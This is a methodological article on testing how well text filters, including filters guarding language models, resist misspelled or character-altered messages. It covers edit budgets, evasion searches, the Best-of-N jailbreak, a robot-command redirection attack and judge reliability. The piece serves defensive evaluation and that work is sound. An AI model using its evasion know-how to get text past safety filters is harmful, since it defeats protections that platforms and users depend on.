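People can read text with far more edits when the new characters look like the old ones. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) asked six people to restore sentences in which a program had replaced up to 80% of the characters with look-alikes. In every condition, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. When the program only added accents, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, about the same as when they copied unaltered ones (72.5%). A person can therefore still read a sentence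 after dozens of look-alike edits, but the limit is much lower when the new letters are unrelated to the old ones.

### How well language models read it

If a filter protects a language model, readability depends on whether the model can understand the misspelled text. *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 accurately reconstructed heavily scrambled words. But a model that can recover the words may still do worse at the task they describe.

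In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typos to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and to MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid questions that models have seen in training. The table gives the accuracies they state in the text; a dash marks a level with no stated figure.

| Model and test | No typos | Typos in 5% of words | Typos in 75% of words |
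|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 66.7% | 51.01% | – |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 82.10% | 74.85% | 68.78% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano, MMLU | 91.26% | 86.45% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-CF | 53.7% | – | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU-CF | 65.3% | – | 59.5% |

GPT-4o mini's MMLU score fell by 7.3 points when 5% of the words had typos, and by only 6.1 more when the share rose to 75%.

The results for Llama are harder to explain. It lost 15.7 points on MMLU with typos in one word in twenty, but only 7.4 on MMLU-CF with typos in three words out of four. If typos only made questions harder to understand, the second loss should be larger. This may be because the model had seen many MMLU questions in training and recognised them less easily once the wording changed. The MMLU figures may therefore overstate how much typos impair understanding.

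Suresh and colleagues also examined Llama with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into a list of active concepts. Misspelled MMLU-CF questions activated up to 10% more concepts than the originals. The researchers consider most of the extra concepts spurious, which suggests that typos add distractions as well as obscuring words.

Other recent tests found smaller losses, or losses that depended on the task. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy keyboard typos in French lowered the accuracy of six models by 0.89 to 4.02 points. One model, Gemma-3-27B-it, lost less with heavy typos than with light ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing slips on different languages' keyboard layouts. Typos did the most harm when models had to reason or write text, and larger models were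 not reliably more robust. The upper end of the window can therefore be lower for a request that needs careful reasoning than for a simple one.

### When the reader is stronger than the filter

The better a reader can follow heavily altered text, the more edits a writer can make to get past a filter and still be understood. A developer who puts a more capable model behind an existing filter may therefore weaken the protection without changing the filter.

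Filters and the models they protect often differ in design. Many filters are encoders, which classify text but don't write replies. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) compared encoders with generative models at identifying events in Bangla text. Errors in the text lowered the F1 score by an average of 11.4 points for XLM-R large, an encoder, but only 2.9 points for Gemma 3 4B, a generative model. Encoders trained on clean news scored higher on clean text, so a developer who compared only those scores would have chosen the less robust kind of model. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy text narrowed the gap considerably.

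Misspelling may be especially likely to affect one model and not another. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that very different models lost performance at nearly the same rate when words were missing, but at different rates when characters were wrong. The paper attributes this to tokenisation, because one wrong character disturbs the sequence of tokens more than a missing word does. A filter and a model reading the same text could fail on different misspellings if their tokenisers differ.

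A misspelled message that the filter can't interpret does little harm if the reader can't interpret it either. Using the same model as both filter and reader doesn't guarantee that both will fail on the same misspellings. David and colleagues tested a probe that used a language model's own hidden states, and it still missed many misspelled requests, even though language models correctly interpreted nearly all the misspelled requests in a separate check.

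### Edits and effort

Someone who types "Visit our casino tonight" with caps lock on makes 20 substitutions, if capitals count as separate characters, with one extra key press. Any simple rule applied to a whole message can likewise make many edits with little effort, and the number depends heavily on the rule. In the experiments by Eger and Benz, a setting p controls the share of words altered and, for some rules, also the share of places altered within each word. With p at 0.8, a message of 20 five-letter words loses about 16 characters if the rule removes last letters (0.8 × 20). It gains about 51 if the rule inserts symbols between letters (0.8 × 0.8 × 20 × 4). A program can apply either rule with almost no work.

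A single edit, by contrast, can take a long time to find. With an alphabet of 55 characters, "Visit our casino tonight" has 2,671 different one-edit versions. Suppose a learned filter allows s of these N versions, and someone who sees only whether each attempt gets through tries them in random order. The average number of attempts needed is

(N + 1) / (s + 1)

If the filter allows four versions, that comes to about 534 attempts, during which the platform could notice the repeated failures and respond.

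Edit distance is still worth measuring, because effort depends on the sender as well as the filter. A better search program reduces the number of attempts but doesn't change the smallest edit that evades the filter. Once one person has found an edit that works, others can copy it without searching. Edit distance therefore measures a weakness in the filter, and the effort of finding that weakness needs a separate measure.

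### Other ways to count

The table applies five measures to two altered versions of "Visit our casino tonight". Both are assumed to pass a hypothetical filter, and the one-letter change is assumed to be among the four versions that took an average of 534 attempts to find. The weighted count adds 1 for an ordinary substitution and 0.02 for a change of capitals.

| Measure | One letter replaced | Everything in capitals |
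|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1 | 20 |
| Edits per character | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Weighted edits | 1 | 0.4 |
| Words touched | 1 | 4 |
| Queries to the filter | 534 | 1 |

By the first, second and fourth measures, the version in capitals is the larger change. By the other two, it is the smaller one.

**Edits per character** make texts of different lengths easier to compare. Eger and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the longer text, which gives a number from 0 to 1. This suits filters that assess the whole message, but it can mislead with keyword filters. Adding a harmless paragraph to a casino advertisement lowers the ratio, although evading the filter still takes the same number of edits. The ratio also breaks the triangle inequality. Changing "ab" to "aba" has a ratio of 1/3, as does changing "aba" to "ba", but changing "ab" directly to "ba" has a ratio of 1. The ratios of successive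 changes can therefore add up to less than the ratio between the original and final texts.

Huang and colleagues allow for length in another way, by counting the texts within the certified radius. The same radius covers more texts when the message is longer. But most of those texts are gibberish, so the count is a poor measure of how many usable evasions the certificate rules out.

**Weighted edits** give each change its own cost, for instance a low one for a look-alike and a high one for an unrelated letter. The table method from the start needs only a small change:

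D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + del(xᵢ),  D(i, j−1) + ins(yⱼ),  D(i−1, j−1) + sub(xᵢ, yⱼ) }

Here del, ins and sub are the costs of deleting, inserting and substituting particular characters, and substituting a character for itself costs nothing.

Seth and colleagues provide evidence that weighting substitutions helps predict whether a word is legible. They collected 30,320 judgments of words with replaced characters and tested several ways of predicting them. Always giving the same answer was right 51.2% of the time. A formula based on the share of letters replaced and how far down a list of look-alikes each replacement came was right 68.0% of the time. Averaging the pixel-by-pixel differences between characters, which is in effect a weighted count of substitutions per character, raised accuracy to 78.8%. A model trained on the judgments reached 86.8%. The experiment covered only substitutions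 in single words, and context would make some of the illegible words readable.

The right weights depend on the reader. Replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet barely affects a person's reading but may completely change a language model's tokens. Low weights also weaken proofs of robustness. If the smallest edit weight is w, a certificate for r edits guarantees robustness only up to a total weight of r × w. For 3 edits and a smallest weight of 0.02, that total is 0.06.

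Counting the number of words changed suits models that read subword tokens. Suresh and colleagues set their typo levels this way. Each of their typos can be a swap, a neighbouring key or a change of capitals, so the same level can involve different numbers of edits. The measure also treats "cazino" and "museum" as equally large changes to "casino", although only "cazino" is still recognisable as the original word.

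The number of queries comes closest to measuring the work of finding an evasion, but it depends on the search as much as on the filter, and a lucky first attempt takes only one query. A low count shows that someone can find an evasion with little work, but a high count may only mean that the search was poor.

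## Choosing and reporting edit budgets in a robustness test

A misspelling test runs a filter on altered copies of messages that it normally blocks and records how many get through at each edit budget k. The same filter can look strong or weak depending on how the tester sets the threshold, picks the messages and averages the results. A test that other people can repeat and interpret has seven steps:

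1. Set the filter's threshold on harmless messages, for example so that it blocks 1% of them, and leave it there.
2. Write down what counts as a character, which edits the test allows and how the filter cleans up text before scoring it.
3. Run the filter on unedited unwanted messages and keep the ones it blocks.
4. Make 1, 2, 4 and 8 random edits to each of these messages and count how many get through. Do the same to harmless messages and count how many the filter blocks.
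5. Search for the smallest edit that gets each unwanted message through, up to 8 edits.
6. Check that the altered messages that got through still mean what the originals did.
7. Report the results at every budget, including k = 0, by message length and by category of harm.

### Before the first edit

The tester should set the threshold on one set of harmless messages and measure the false positive rate on another, because the threshold fits the first set. The second set has to be large. If a filter blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

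A difference between two texts can safely count as zero edits only if the filter's own clean-up removes it. If the tester ignores capitals but the filter doesn't, "CASINO" is zero edits from "casino", yet the filter may allow one and block the other. The minimum evading distance would then be zero. The choice of permitted edits also affects the distance. Huang and colleagues point out that if a test allows deletions but not insertions, the distance depends on the direction. For example, one deletion turns "casino" into "casin", but reversing the change requires an insertion.

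Because the test keeps only messages that the filter blocks, the evasion rate at k = 0 is always zero. At k = 0, the report should instead give the share of all unwanted messages that the filter blocks unedited, because otherwise a filter that blocks only the most blatant messages can look very robust. Suppose one filter blocks 90% of unwanted messages, and 30% of those get through within four edits. It still catches 63% of the total (0.9 × 0.7). Another filter blocks only 60%, and 10% of those get through within four edits, so it catches 54%. The second filter has the lower evasion rate but lets more unwanted messages through. Some of the test messages should also be newly written, since a filter may do much worse on unfamiliar wording than on public test prompts.

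### Random edits and searched edits

The random edits estimate the effect of accidental misspelling, so they should resemble real typing errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* criticises tests that randomly change characters without accounting for keyboard layout or how people type with ten fingers.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish natural misspellings found in real text, synthetic ones generated by a program, and hybrids, in which a program inserts real misspellings into correct sentences. Natural misspellings are the most realistic, but unlike hybrids, they come without a correct version, so the tester has to reconstruct the intended text before counting edits.

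When a test adds edits one after another, a later edit can undo an earlier one. Ismailov and Asanova made up to ten successive changes to each programming problem and stopped when a change reproduced a text they already had. These early stops left 11,853 pairs of model and prompt, out of the 18,000 that their design would give for six models. A tester should therefore record the final text's edit distance instead of the number of steps, and state how many messages each result is based on.

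The worst-case results need only one search per message to cover every budget. If the search gets a message past the filter with 3 edits, the message counts as evaded at budgets of 4 and 8 but not at 1 or 2. The evasion rate can't fall as the budget rises, so a drop means the test software has a bug. If random edits get a message through with fewer edits than the search needed, the smaller number replaces the search's result.

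Searches often leave in unnecessary edits. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, the study of robots that follow written commands, removes changes from each successful command one at a time and keeps the shortest version that still works. A filter tester can do the same with only a few extra queries and get a tighter upper bound on the number of edits needed to evade the filter.

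### How large the largest budget should be

The largest k in a test needs to be high enough to include the misspellings that people already write. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* traces the 80% figure for single errors to a 1964 study of words that an information retrieval system had rejected, and says that error patterns vary greatly between applications. *Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm Based on Yahoo! N-Grams Dataset* (2012) cites a range of 70% to 95%, depending on the text.

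Words misspelled by sound can be more than two edits from the original, so *LipSpell* (2026), a spelling corrector, handles them in a separate stage. *Automatic Spell Checker and Correction for Under-represented Spoken Languages* (2023) uses a collection of misspelled words in Wolof, a West African language. The most common distance in that collection was three edits, and a few words were 11 to 13 edits away. An edit budget that suits English may be too small for another language.

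These figures are for single words, while k applies to a whole message. If people misspell 2% of words, a 20-word message contains 0.4 misspelled words on average and a 200-word message contains four. Eight edits are enough for four misspelled words even if every error is a two-edit swap. A developer with access to a platform's own messages can improve on these averages by pairing altered messages with their intended versions and finding the distance that covers, say, 99% of them.

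Readability sets the upper limit on the edit budget, because no one can follow a message with too many edits. The tester can show people messages with 4, 8 and 16 edits and ask them to write down the originals. More edits also leave more possible originals for each word. *PERCORE* (2024), a spelling corrector for Persian, finds an average of 5 candidate words at an edit distance of one and 23 when it allows two. If 99% of the altered messages on a platform are within five edits of the original, and most readers can follow messages with up to ten, a largest budget of 8 is reasonable.

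#### Short and long messages

Eight edits can change a third of the characters in "Visit our casino tonight" but only 1% of an 800-character message. Some researchers therefore set the budget as a share of the text's length. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, replaces 10% of the characters. A 10% budget allows two edits in the casino message, just enough to swap two adjacent letters, and 80 in the long one.

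Proportional budgets and edits per character both suit keyword filters poorly, so it is simpler to keep the budgets fixed and report results separately for short, medium and long messages.

An overall evasion rate depends on the mix of message lengths in the test. Suppose four edits are enough to get 60% of short messages and 20% of long ones past a filter. With the same filter and the same search, the overall rate is 52% if 80% of the test messages are short, and 28% if 80% are long. Categories of harm need separate results for the same reason. A filter may recognise one category by a few words, which are easy to misspell, and another by the overall meaning of the message.

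### Why the average over successes misleads

The average number of edits among the messages that got through is a flawed summary because it leaves out every message that the search failed to get past the filter.

Suppose a tester runs the same search against two filters, with ten messages each and a limit of eight edits per message. Against Filter A, the search gets eight messages through, one at each edit count from 1 to 8, and fails on two. Against Filter B, it gets three messages through, with 1, 2 and 3 edits, and fails on seven.

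| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean edits, successes only | 4.5 | 2 |
| Median edits, successes only | 4.5 | 2 |
| Evasion rate at k = 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Evasion rate at k = 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Evasion rate at k = 4 | 40% | 30% |
| Evasion rate at k = 8 | 80% | 30% |
| Median edits, all ten messages | 5.5 | more than 8 |

At every budget, Filter B lets through no more messages than Filter A, even though Filter A looks more than twice as robust by the first two measures. Filter B could be Filter A after a developer has changed it to catch the five messages that used to get through with 4 to 8 edits. That change lowers the mean from 4.5 to 2 because the average no longer includes those five messages, only the ones that get through with fewer edits.

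The evasion rates avoid this by dividing by all ten messages. A median also avoids it if the unbroken messages are ranked highest, as "more than 8". Their exact distances aren't needed if the search broke at least half the messages; otherwise the median is itself "more than 8". A mean over all ten would need a made-up number for the unbroken messages. Using 9 gives 5.4 for Filter A and 6.9 for Filter B, which is the right order, but the values depend on the limit at which the search stopped.

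Even the corrected median can hide how well a filter handles small misspellings, so readers need the whole curve to see both. One filter may lose 40% of its messages at a single edit and no more after that, while another loses none up to four edits and 90% at eight. The first has the higher median, but the second is much better against small misspellings.

Averaging edit distance over successful attacks only is an established convention. The robot study does this for nine robot-control models and reports distances from 2.4 to 5.4. It also reports the success rates, which are so high (82.8% to 97.5%) that including the failures would probably change the distances little. The paper calls these distances medians, but a median of whole numbers is either whole or ends in .5, so most of them must be some other kind of average. The study also averages the number of queries over successful attacks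 only, which leaves out the queries spent on failed ones.

### What a limited number of messages and tries can show

With ten messages per filter, even a large difference may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the evasion rate at k = 8 is about 49% to 94% for Filter A and 11% to 60% for Filter B, so the intervals overlap.

Finding no evasions at all doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true evasion rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen messages all hold is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

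p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 messages, this is about 1%. A platform that receives 100,000 such messages a day might still have about 1,000 that someone could get past the filter within the edit budget.

Dividing the results into groups increases the uncertainty in each group's evasion rate. Splitting the 300 messages by both length (three bands) and harm (five categories) would leave only 20 in each group, and finding no evasions among 20 messages is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. Reporting length and harm in separate tables keeps the groups at about 100 and 60 messages, where finding no evasions is compatible with true rates of up to 3% and 5%, respectively.

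A few printed examples don't establish how often alterations fool a filter. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tried a fixed set of alterations on a text-message spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The alterations changed the filter's confidence only slightly in the examples it prints, but the paper calls for tests on many messages with summary statistics.

#### Repeated tries and search effort

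A person whose message is blocked can try again. If 2% of the random four-edit versions of a message get past the filter, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 independent tries will succeed (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A report on random edits should therefore give the average success rate per try, the share of messages for which at least one try succeeded, and the number of tries per message.

Search results also depend on the effort put into the search. The report should name the search program, say whether it had access to the filter's scores or only its decisions, and give the limit on queries per message. In the robot study, the search needed more queries when it could change fewer tokens of the instruction. If the same holds for filters, a search with a fixed query limit is most likely to miss evasions at the smallest budgets, making the filter look more robust there than it is. If a certified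 radius is available, the report should include it, because a proof doesn't depend on search effort.

### Checking meaning with unreliable judges

A search produces far more altered texts than people can read, so testers often use a language model to judge them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable such judges are. The researchers ran five attack methods against four language models and collected responses that an initial automatic judge had marked as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and, by the paper's counts, agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful.

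The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless. Average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% that guessing would achieve. Changing the judges' thresholds didn't help much. Combining several judges didn't help much either, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

Repeated tries give a judge's errors more chances to inflate an attack's measured success rate. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge marks even one response as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

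These judges assessed whether a model's response was harmful, not whether a misspelled message kept its meaning, so their accuracies don't carry over directly. But errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of texts whose meaning has changed. If a search produces 100 such texts for one message, the judge has an 87% chance of accepting at least one, assuming independent errors, and the search then records a false evasion. Because the minimum evading distance is the smallest one found, a single mistake at one or two edits can make the reported distance for that message too small.

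*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. If a judge accepts evasions for 120 of 300 messages, and people confirm 35 of the 50 they check, the corrected evasion rate is 40% × 0.7 = 28%. This gives a better total, but it doesn't show which messages the judge got wrong or count real evasions that the judge rejected. The paper also recommends collecting several positive verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first.

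A more direct remedy for a misspelling test is to have a person compare each original message with the evading version that has the fewest edits. If the meaning has changed, the search continues. With 300 messages, this takes a few hundred short comparisons.

For the NoisyHate benchmark, Ye and colleagues had five crowd workers assess each pair of sentences. As an attention check, the workers first had to click on the altered word. This check removed 413 pairs, and the workers accepted 78% of the rest. The benchmark's total losses include those 413 pairs, so they overstate how many alterations the workers rejected.

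### Fixed catalogues of alterations

Two studies that report results for "typos" may have made quite different changes. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a free tool from IBM Research that addresses this with a catalogue of 68 named alterations in 11 families, including typos, look-alike characters, layout changes and paraphrases. Each call makes one alteration. Alterations that don't rely on a language model always give the same output for the same text, settings and random seed. One entry returns the text unchanged, so a tester can check that the test software itself doesn't affect the filter's decisions.

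Tran tested whether the alterations preserve meaning by combining a language model's judgment with the edit distance divided by text length. The edit distance guards against the model approving texts merely because they have hardly changed. On average, the model judged the meaning to be the same in 67% of the cases that should preserve it and 15% of those that deliberately change the content. The rate was 100% for layout changes and 74% for word-level changes, which include typos. These rates come from only six input texts, so they are weak evidence about any single alteration.

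A shared catalogue of alterations makes studies comparable, but it can't replace a search, because a developer can train a filter on every entry without making it robust to other changes. The entries also don't correspond to edit budgets, since one may double a single space and another may put the whole text in capitals. A tester who uses the catalogue should also calculate and report the edit distance for each altered message.

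Comparisons also require the filter's version and the test date. Ye and colleagues retested four altered comments that earlier papers had used against Perspective API, the toxicity scoring service. The comments had scored between 0.07 and 0.27 in those papers, but scored between 0.55 and 0.88 in 2022. These results show that an old evasion result may no longer apply, although four examples are too few to measure how much the service improved overall.

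### The false positive rate beside every gain

A developer who reports that a defence has lowered the evasion rate should also report the false positive rate before and after. If the defence blocks more harmless messages, the developer should lower the original filter's threshold until it blocks just as many, then test it again on the same unwanted messages. Suppose a spelling corrector cuts the evasion rate at k = 2 from 40% to 25% but raises the false positive rate from 1% to 2%. If the original filter's evasion rate also falls to 25% when its threshold is lowered to block 2% of harmless messages, the corrector is no better than a lower threshold.

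The robot study also reports two figures for each defence, the attack's success rate and the share of normal performance the robot kept, so readers can weigh the protection against the lost performance. Correcting the spelling of instructions lowered the success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%, and the robot kept 96.9% of its normal performance. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one on an approved list lowered the success rate to 7.4% and kept 94.2% of performance. NFKC normalisation lowered the success rate only to 92.4% but kept 99.7% of performance.

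Harmless messages contain typos too, so the tester should also report the false positive rate on edited harmless text at each edit budget k. Otherwise, a filter that blocks text just for odd spelling, as some guard models do, will appear robust.

### Standards and official guidance

The closest match among published standards is IEEE 3168-2024, a standard for testing the robustness of language-processing services that use machine learning. Its summary (IEEE, 2024) covers random deletion, addition and repetition of characters or words, as well as characters, words and sentences chosen by an attack program to cause errors. The standard defines test cases and robustness metrics, and applies before and after a service goes into use. The summary includes no edit budget or pass mark.

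ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report from two international standards bodies, gives an overview of robustness assessment for neural networks. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the report can be used to choose among statistical, formal and empirical methods, set robustness objectives, prepare test data and document the evidence. It offers guidance on planning a test but nothing specific to misspelling.

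In the United Kingdom, robustness is part of an official accreditation scheme. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a platform to use accredited technology to detect terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026, following Ofcom's advice.

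The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (May 2026) requires developers to show that their technology can "effectively respond to a wide range of adversarial attacks". It defines these attacks to include "input perturbations", a term broad enough to cover misspellings. It also requires developers to evaluate the false positive rate.

Assessors give each of the developer's answers to a set of questions 0, 1 or 5 points, then convert the total for each objective to a score out of 100. The developer must score 80 on the objective for performance metrics, which include the false positive rate. It needs only 40 on the objective for attacks, though it must score 60 on the robustness objectives together. If the objective for attacks had five questions, a developer could score 40 by giving full evidence for two and none for the other three.

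In its sample questions, Ofcom asks for the mean and variance of performance metrics, breakdowns of false positives by content type and language, and tests on text of different lengths and encodings. These requests are close to the reporting described here, but the draft sets no edit budget and names no search method. Ofcom also decided against mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), so the evidence can come from the developer's own tests.

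### A reporting template

The entries below describe an imaginary filter. The first table records how the tester ran the test.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Filter and date | Version 3.2, tested 10–14 November 2026 |
| False positive rate | 1.1% of 10,000 harmless messages not used to set the threshold |
| Counting rule | Unicode code points in the raw text; capitals count; insertions, deletions and substitutions allowed |
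| Unwanted messages | 360 collected, 300 blocked unedited (83%) |
| Random edits | Keyboard slips, 20 tries per message at each k |
| Search | Greedy, with access to scores, at most 5,000 queries per message; unnecessary edits removed |
| Meaning check | One person compared each smallest evading text with its original; a second person rechecked 50 |
| Median smallest edit found | 5, counting the 87 unbroken messages as "more than 8" |
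| Certified radius | None available |

The second gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the search. The tester repeats it for each length band and each category of harm.

| k | Evasion rate, random edits (average per try) | Evasion rate, worst edits found | Harmless messages blocked after random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 12% (9–16%) | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2% | 27% (22–32%) | 1.4% |
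| 4 | 5% | 48% (42–54%) | 1.9% |
| 8 | 11% | 71% (66–76%) | 3.0% |
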